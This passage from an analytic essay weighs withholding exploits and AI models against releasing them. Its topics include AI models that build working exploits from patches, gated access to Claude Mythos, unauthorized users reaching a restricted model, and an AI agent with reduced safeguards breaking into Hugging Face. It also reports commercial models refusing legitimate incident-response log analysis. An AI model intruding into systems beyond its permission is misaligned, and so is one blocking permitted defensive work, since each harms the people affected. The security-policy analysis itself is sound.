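| Firefox: crashes from 18 patches | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crashes from 21 patches | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: complete control | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. If it had started when Mozilla's fix appeared in the public source code, it would have finished the first exploit 18 days before users could install the new version of Firefox. The 18 Windows crashes took less than six hours and cost about $2,200. The eight exploits that gave complete control cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

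Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a lone operator with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The Windows exploits cost more than that in total, and most of the 21 patches did not lead to a working exploit. Experts had also built the test environment and prepared the comparisons of old and new code. But anyone who needs only one good exploit can ignore the failures, and $2,000 is very little compared with the cost of several weeks of a specialist's time.

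The exploits were also only part of a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the computer. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. Those safeguards do not stop an attacker who uses an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still good at exploiting flaws after Moonshot's cuts.

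Many finders publish a proof of concept that only crashes the program, so the protection from partial release depends on how hard it is to turn a crash into an exploit. The second stage of the Firefox test gave the models a crash to start from, so it roughly measured how much such a proof of concept helps an attacker who has an AI model. Opus 4.8 turned very few crashes into exploits, and none on Windows, where it had to find the crashes itself. Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time. Publishing the crash but withholding the exploit was therefore still a real obstacle to Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, but much less of one to Mythos Preview.

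Makers may also need to rethink which flaws are safe to describe. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and its ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult. It had put 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in its two lowest categories, but Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those and gained complete control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

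An expert working with an AI model can be faster than either alone. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to build a working exploit from later React security patches in half an hour. Anand says experienced engineers used to need days for this. These were different flaws, so the result does not show that a React2Shell exploit could have been built in 30 minutes, but a 30-hour delay now looks fairly long for a flaw of this sort.

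### The case for withholding in 2026

Withholding an exploit may achieve little if anyone with a few thousand dollars can rebuild it from the patch. Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, makes a similar argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He argues that capable attackers, especially those who work for governments, will write their own exploit if a flaw is worth the trouble. Withholding the proof of concept (PoC) then mostly deprives defenders, who need it to see how an attack behaves and whether their products would detect it. McKee adds that defenders now benefit from a published PoC much sooner, because AI models can turn it into detection rules within seconds.

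McKee admits that public code will lead more people to attack who could not have written it themselves. McKee considers this the smaller danger, because an attack that defenders have never seen is worse than one that many amateurs are attempting. React2Shell makes that ranking doubtful, because many attackers copied maple3142's technique and did real damage even though every defender could study the same code. Rapid7 also has an interest in the question, since it maintains Metasploit and sells products that test defences with public exploits. That does not make McKee wrong, and the article ends by asking for a middle ground in which researchers publish with discipline.

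AI weakens both the case for withholding exploits and McKee's argument that publishing them helps defenders. If a model can build an exploit from a patch, a security company can use one to build the exploit privately and write detection rules from it, without waiting for anyone to publish. This works best for large companies. A small one may not have $2,000 to spend on every serious flaw, and the safeguards on commercial models may stop its staff from trying. Publishing one good PoC would save all these companies the work of building their own, but it would also save attackers that work.

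Anand's argument is about an earlier stage, the agreed delay before a flaw is made public. In coordinated disclosure this delay is traditionally up to 90 days, on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026, the company replied that ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. In another case, a finder agreed with the makers of several Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any of the makers had a patch ready.

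These cases show that silence about an unpatched flaw is riskier than it used to be. Anand concludes that makers should repair critical flaws at once, that finders should agree to shorter delays, and that administrators should install patches immediately. Under these recommendations, a finder can push for a quick patch and still withhold the exploit for a few days after its release.

A short delay of this kind still seems worthwhile for difficult flaws, where developing the missing exploit would cost an attacker thousands of dollars or require a model few people can use. It is less useful for simple flaws in open-source software, where it may delay attackers by only hours. In both cases, the finder can reduce the disadvantage to defenders by publishing a reliable scanner with the patch. Judging by the ROCA tool, a scanner will also help some attackers, but a good one would have spared many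 companies the confusion of React2Shell's first day.

Withholding cannot delay an attacker who already knows about the flaw. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, set off mass patching worldwide, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). Amazon's decoy computers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the public announcement (Moses, Amazon security blog), so the attacker did not need a patch or a proof-of-concept exploit.

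Most of the attackers came later, with mass activity beginning shortly after the patches came out on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. A day earlier, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) had reported that public proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) were appearing at about the same time as the patches. Because the patches and PoCs appeared so close together, we cannot tell from the dates alone whether the later attackers learned more from the patches or from the PoCs.

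## Giving the withheld part to selected people first

Before React's developers announced the React2Shell flaw, they told hosting companies about it so the companies could set up protections. Developers of AI tools often do something similar, called gated access, in which they give a withheld model or dataset to a chosen group first. The group can test the tool or fix the weaknesses it exposes, while most people who might misuse the withheld part should still be unable to get it.

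People usually apply or are invited. The owner checks who they are and what they want to do, and they accept terms before getting access. The check can be as light as a web search or as heavy as a review involving the US government. It matters at least as much whether people receive a copy of the withheld part or only use it on the owner's computers, because nobody can reliably take back a copy.

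Recipients can also give a secret away by accident. On sylvie.fyi, Lachlan Davidson's research partner, Sylvie, recalls that the two finders of React2Shell signed an agreement not to help anyone else work out the exploit unless both consented. Neither broke it, but Amazon published the firewall rules it used to block the attack, and Sylvie believes these gave a big clue to the people who built the first public exploit.

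### Handing over a copy

In 2019, Rowan Zellers used one of the simplest screening methods. When researchers emailed him for the largest versions of Grover, his team's fake-news model, he searched for each person's name. This takes a few minutes and deters people who want to stay anonymous. It would not necessarily catch someone impersonating a real researcher, and Zellers could do little about a copy once he had sent it. The stakes were fairly low, since anyone he refused could train a model with Grover's public code.

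OpenAI gave only four research organisations access to the unreleased full-size GPT-2 model, under a non-commercial legal agreement. It also published the agreement so that others could use it. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's articles, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas studied how well statistical methods could detect the model's text after further training. OpenAI said that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the model, so giving them access was also a way to gather evidence for that decision.

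A contract can deter partners from copying a file but cannot stop them. It works mainly because a known university has a reputation and money to lose, and because it is easy to find out which of four partners broke it. Both advantages shrink as the group grows.

Many more people were eligible for Meta's first LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta invited researchers at universities, companies, governments and charities to apply for the weights, decided on each application individually and required a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept giving the models to approved researchers. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

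A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4% with four recipients and about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). Better vetting lowers the chance for each person, but a single leak makes the restriction useless against anyone willing to look for the file.

### A committee for biological data

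Microsoft and its partners used a more elaborate system of controlled access for a 2025 study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence codes for a dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that open-source AI software could redesign such proteins in ways that screening tools did not reliably detect. The researchers then developed patches that greatly improved detection.

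The study's data and code would help people who test screening tools, but might also help someone evade a tool that hasn't been patched. The researchers therefore let IBBIS, a non-profit that works on biological security, decide who gets access. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Approved users sign agreements with non-disclosure terms, and IBBIS can open up material once the risk has subsided.

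An outside gatekeeper has no product to protect and can keep answering requests after the researchers have moved on. IBBIS was only partly an outsider here, since Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS employee among the study's contributors. The list also includes people from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and IDT, so some of the companies that most needed the findings had them before anyone could apply for access. IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied or how many it has turned down, so it is hard to tell whether many outside researchers get access or hardly any.

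The gate is also unlikely to stop a skilled attacker, who could run the same open-source software and produce new variants. Withholding the toxic molecules, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did, has much the same weakness.

Checking people can help when a filter misses a dangerous request. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that filters may miss such requests because software still cannot reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three levels of customer checks, modelled on the rules against money laundering. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also recommends stricter access for riskier tools. It adds that controlling access lets the owner oversee how people use a tool. Neither proposal can do much about a tool that is already free to download.

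### Project Glasswing

The largest recent case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later turned security patches into working exploits in the company's tests. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

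Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements, and that for most of the partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

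When places are scarce, it makes sense to choose the organisations whose failure would do the most damage. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way. Two private companies were largely deciding whose software would get the best protection first, although Anthropic consulted the US government.

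Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, despite the restrictions on access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

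These people had never applied, so no check on applicants would have caught them. Anthropic was still in a better position than Meta had been after the LLaMA leak, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could shut intruders out once it knew about them. It apparently didn't find out for two weeks, and then only through a journalist.

On 9 June, two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview), with safeguards that pass questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. From then on, Anthropic withheld permission to use the model for certain work, while the public could use it for nearly everything else.

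Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release a model with these abilities. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have compensated for imprecision by blocking a lot. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work.

Days after the release, the US government barred foreign users from both models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations regained access first.

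### A stricter check on applicants

By October, Anthropic was running a much more detailed system for deciding who gets access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers that reduce the safeguards on several models, including the latest version of Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
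| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must have a passport or similar document ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also show evidence that it does this kind of work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

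Members accept terms that forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses. Most must let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse. They need separate approval to do security work for customers. An organisation that exceeds its user limit can lose access until it is back within the limit, and Anthropic can withdraw access entirely if it sees a violation.

This is a far stronger check than a web search, but parts of it still rely on trust. Organisations attest that they have security measures such as background checks, and an honest company with a careless employee could pass every test. The evidence required also favours established firms. A talented newcomer can get Defense Access but must join or build an organisation before applying for further access.

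Another way to widen access is to share the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This could help hospitals and small companies that would never qualify for direct access, and it is probably safer than giving them the model. A list of flaws is still sensitive, though. Anthropic's scanning product is meant for code the customer owns, but ownership may be hard to verify when anyone can copy open-source code.

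### How many flaws the partners fixed

Finding a flaw early helps users only if someone fixes it before attackers find it. Anthropic reports many of the flaws it finds to the maintainers of open-source software and publishes running totals, including those for May (quoted in Openwall, 2026) and November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
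| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger may show fewer fixes than the 629 in Anthropic's totals because it lags behind them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in an earlier update, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 in the totals.

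Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of these to be real. Garrity reports that, among the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had already fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

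Anthropic tried to ease the shortage of reviewers with a free scanning service for open-source projects that ask for it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that this moves the checking to maintainers, and notes that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that none of these counts includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those repairs could be substantial, since Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Early access has probably helped large companies more than open-source projects, because the companies can assign paid staff to handle many reports at once, while many open-source projects depend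 on volunteers.

### Proving possession with a hash

Outsiders cannot check a claim about thousands of secret flaws. A hash commitment, which the Partnership on AI suggested for unpublished papers, lets them partly check it later. The finder publishes the hash of a file describing the flaws now and the file itself later, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file has not changed. This works because the same file always produces the same hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file or make a different file that matches it.

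Sylvie posted a hash of the React2Shell proof of concept on Twitter a few days before the announcement, mostly for fun. Anthropic did the same on a much larger scale for unpatched flaws. When it announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) listed 15 hashes of reports and exploits and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

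By November the ledger held 7,349 hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after telling the maintainer, and names the software when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Readers can then download the document and check it against the hash.

A hash proves very little until then. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Even a genuine report may describe a flaw that is harmless or that someone else found first. Of the ledger's 7,349 hashes, Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates of its other findings and withdrawn 419, so 28% did not represent a separate, current finding.

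A hash shows that a document existed when the hash became public, but it doesn't verify the ledger's "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier. A finder could also publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes this easier to notice, although outsiders may never see the documents behind entries that Anthropic withdraws.

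Publishing the hash of a short or predictable document is risky, because someone can guess the text and check each guess against the hash. A detailed report avoids this problem, but the people who run the affected software can't learn from its hash what they need to protect.

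## Who is delayed: attackers, defenders and researchers

Withholding part of a tool delays some people more than others. With GPT-2, people who could only download a model waited months longer than teams that could train one. Defenders and researchers also have to wait, and some have fewer ways around a restriction than attackers do. Commey has modeled this mathematically.

### How fast each group finds a substitute

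The model has three groups. Skilled attackers, such as organised criminals and state agencies, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunists would misuse a tool that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to get one. Defenders include security teams and the many people who maintain open-source software.

Commey assumes that each group i finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_i per year, so its chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already been looking. The average wait is 1/λ_i years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λ_i·t), which falls from 1 towards 0 over time.

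A public release gives everyone the tool at once, but it makes no difference to a group that would have had a substitute by then anyway. So release adds this much to a group's expected capability at time t:

q_i × e^(−λ_i·t)

Here q_i is how useful the tool is to the group. The table uses the rates Commey takes as a starting point and sets q_i to 1 for every group to keep the comparison simple.

| | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Added by release at one year |
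|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 1 |

At these rates, release helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps opportunists most of all.

Commey proves that withholding gives skilled attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when λ_S, the rate at which those attackers find substitutes, is higher than λ_D, the defenders' rate. The advantage is the difference in how long each group has the capability, with later years counting for less. At the starting rates, it is about two months. Commey calls the result elementary, and it is close to a tautology, since whichever group finds substitutes faster will have them for longer. It is still useful because people who defend withholding often talk about delay without estimating either rate.

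Attackers can be slower than defenders to find substitutes for a withheld tool. Suppose λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, so that attackers wait five years on average and defenders eight months. Over one year, release then adds e^(−0.2), or 0.819, to the attackers' capability and e^(−1.5), or 0.223, to the defenders'. The attackers gain 3.7 times as much, so withholding makes good sense. Attackers can also gain more from release when they are faster, if the tool is useful enough to them. If they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5) but get five times as much use out of the tool, release adds 0.677 to their capability and slightly less, 0.607, to the defenders'.

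Withholding works best against opportunists, because few of them would find a substitute on their own. This is the main reason a high λ_S does not by itself justify release. A state agency may already have an equivalent tool, but release could still add thousands of less capable attackers.

However, the groups in Commey's model search independently, while real opportunists mostly use what skilled people share, as they did with maple3142's React2Shell exploit. The delay for opportunists therefore depends mostly on how soon a skilled person publishes. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out common shocks such as publication, which give many people access at once.

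Open-weight models are a regular source of them. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Both gaps are much shorter than the average waits of more than a year in the table, so the table probably overstates how long a company can keep a general model's hacking ability from others.

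Not everyone can use a published model on the day it comes out. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and a national laboratory can get these much more easily than a small hospital can. Even when a model is released to everyone at once, some attackers may be able to use it before many defenders can.

### The defenders' head start

A developer that gives a tool to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, hopes they will protect their systems before attackers have anything similar. Commey treats this as a race. Defenders put their protection in place at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ_S, and the developer releases the tool to everyone after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers and the public release is

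μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)·τ))

The fraction at the start is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

If slow defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), fast attackers need three months (λ_S = 4) and the head start is one year, the defenders' chance is about 0.11. A longer head start would hardly help, because their chance would reach only 1/9, or 0.111, even if the developer never released the tool. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise their chance to 0.20.

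A head start is much more likely to succeed at Commey's starting rates, where defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year. At those rates, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. A two-month head start, roughly the time between the launch of Glasswing and the public release of Claude Fable 5, succeeds 32% of the time. These rates are not measurements of Glasswing, but the comparison shows how much of a short head start defenders can lose just by deploying slowly.

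Commey concludes that developers should tie the end of a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. This is sensible, but developers may wait a long time for those results. Rivals may also end the head start early by releasing an equivalent tool before the patches are ready.

### Why the model cannot yet pick a policy

Commey chose the model's numbers to illustrate how it works and did not estimate them from data. To see how much they matter, Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing the weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

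These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time when Commey narrowed the range and 32.3% when Commey widened it. Someone who wanted to support a particular policy could make it win much more often by choosing the ranges.

Within the main set of combinations, controlled access came out best in 2.5% of those where opportunists did the least harm and 38.2% of those where they did the most. The attackers' speed mattered less. Controlled access came out best in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers were slowest relative to defenders and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. This suggests that a developer should worry at least as much about how many opportunists a release would create as about whether a foreign government already has the capability. Both comparisons depend on Commey's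 ranges.

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. At least one serious case concerns blocked defensive work. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it had been running with reduced safeguards.

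Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. The intruding agent had been working under fewer restrictions than the commercial models.

Commey could not establish how long the refusals delayed the team. Hugging Face is also unusually able to run its own model, and a company with less expertise might have been stuck. Even so, Hugging Face recommended that commercial providers keep their safeguards, and that response teams have their own vetted model ready for work that commercial models refuse.

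### When publication helps defence more than attack

Commey's rates quantify part of the framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which sets out what determines whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders more if they did not already know about the problem, if an effective defence exists, and if they can spread that defence easily.

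A publication most helps people who can use the research but could not have done it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in the "Goldilocks zone". This group differs for each part of a release. A new idea is most useful to experts who nearly had it, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who could not afford the training. Withholding the weights but publishing the rest therefore protects mainly against people with too little money or compute.

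Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws are well suited to publication. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same flaw. Flaws in physical locks are much less suited to publication. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

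Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI research exposes are often closer to flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, than to flaws in software. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, a habit that is useful in ordinary life and very hard to change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on large numbers of private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't consider the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

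Commey counts rival releases among the ways a group can get a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe, by contrast, want researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what rule the whole field should follow, because otherwise every laboratory could publish on the grounds that another was about to, even if all of them would have preferred to wait.

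This rule is better when a few laboratories could realistically hold back together, and it resembles the argument that persuaded Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. It is harder to apply in 2026, when companies in several countries have commercial reasons to publish weights. If a developer withholds alone, nobody may follow its example, and Commey's method then gives a more realistic estimate of what withholding achieves.

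### How many organisations patch in time

The case for publishing software flaws depends on how quickly patches spread compared with attacks. A simple calculation of our own, which does not come from Commey or from Shevlane and Dafoe, gives a rough idea. Suppose that half of all organisations install a patch within 22 days, and that they patch at a constant rate. The share that has patched after t days is then

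1 − 2^(−t/22)

| Time since the patch | Share patched | An exploit or attack that took about this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | Claude Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit |
| 30 hours | 4% | First public React2Shell exploit |
| 2 weeks | 36% | Public exploit for Citrix Bleed |
| 60 days | 85% | WannaCry |

Most organisations have patched if an attacker takes two months after a patch's release to build an exploit, but nearly all are still exposed if it takes 30 hours. Even after two months, WannaCry infected many computers in organisations that hadn't patched. Each extra day of delay lets about 3% of the remaining organisations patch, so a finder who withholds an exploit for a weekend protects only a few of them.

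Organisations don't patch at a constant rate. They hurry when a flaw is as serious as React2Shell, so more than 4% may have patched within 30 hours. Some never patch at all. The estimates also depend on the 22-day figure. If organisations took 53 days on average, the lower of the two averages in Cyentia's data, about 2% would have patched after 30 hours and 68% after 60 days.

The calculation also counts every organisation equally. If the 4% includes the largest hosting companies, which can protect many websites at once, 30 hours is much more useful than the calculation suggests. This is a good reason to warn such companies early, as React's developers did.

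When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, building an exploit from a patch usually took weeks. An AI model can now sometimes do it in an hour, so publishing a flaw favours defenders less than it did. Software flaws can still be completely repaired, and the repair eventually reaches most users, but there is no equivalent repair for people's trust in a familiar voice, which voice cloning exploits.

### Researchers who need the original

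Commey's model has no separate group for researchers. Many researchers can use a substitute, like anyone else. For example, any good language model will do for a study of how readers react to machine-written news. But a researcher who wants to check a claim about a particular model needs that model, and has to wait until the developer releases the missing part or grants access.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, raised this problem within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement in February 2019. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but had not given it to academics. The public got alarming headlines and a short list of possible risks, while independent researchers could neither judge whether the risks were real nor work on countermeasures. The EFF wanted OpenAI to at least offer academics the full model.

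The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure in software security, because OpenAI had no software maker to warn and had announced no date for publication. It expected the danger to grow during the delay, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public still did not understand the model. It also feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example and publish less.

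The EFF was too pessimistic about the lack of a plan, since OpenAI published the whole model by November. But the early access OpenAI gave four research organisations was roughly the EFF's proposal on a small scale. It took OpenAI little effort and could have come before the press coverage. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce. That is a reason to keep the model from the general public, but hardly from academics.

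Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, argues in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that withholding research models could make the threat of machine-written fake news worse, because defenders need the models to build detectors. After further training, Grover could detect its own fake news with 92% to 97% accuracy. It also recognised 96% of GPT-2's articles as fake without having trained on any. Training the largest version cost $35,000, which a serious propagandist could easily pay, so Zellers thought withholding it would mainly hinder researchers.

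Zellers considered letting researchers use Grover on his team's computers without seeing its weights. He expected this would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research. Building a detector from Grover, for instance, required changing its weights.

A detector can also help an attacker, which weakens this argument. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when someone used Grover's detector to filter Grover's own articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. They count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Zellers' team did not make the largest model freely available at first, but shared it with more than 30 research teams that applied. In Commey's terms, this sped up the defenders while giving opportunists very little. Zellers' argument therefore supports sharing the weights with researchers more clearly than releasing them to everyone.

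### A result that critics could not check

Withholding can also leave a well-known claim unsettled. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI models could exploit flaws that were already public. They collected 15 flaws in open-source software and built an agent, a 91-line program that lets a model use tools such as a web browser, a search engine and a command line.

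GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded, and GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Without the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15. The researchers estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert.

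Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI, which asked them not to publish their prompts. They agreed, and offered the prompts on request.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, security researcher Rohlf (2024) suggests that the agent, which could search the web, may simply have found and copied public exploits. Rohlf found such exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the US government's vulnerability database. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 one of the official descriptions without web access. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

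Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. This does not answer Rohlf's objection, because an agent with a search engine could have looked them up. Rohlf could not prove the alternative explanation either, because the group had published neither its code nor the agent's output.

The prompts alone would probably not have settled the dispute. A record of the agent's actions would have shown whether it had opened a page containing an exploit, and rerunning the test without web search would have been better still. For flaws whose exploits were already public, withholding that record protected hardly anyone and left readers unable to tell whether the agent had devised the exploits or looked them up.

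Fang and colleagues had the same trouble with another group's agent, which had apparently done much worse at hacking than theirs. They could not tell why, because that group had not published the agent's details. They guessed that the prompt accounted for most of the difference, but they withheld their own prompt too.

*Agentic AI Security* (2025) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) both repeat the 87% figure without mentioning the 40% or Rohlf's objection. The later survey also says that GPT-4 outperformed commercial vulnerability scanners, but Fang and colleagues had tested two open-source ones. One of them, Metasploit, could not run on several of the flaws.

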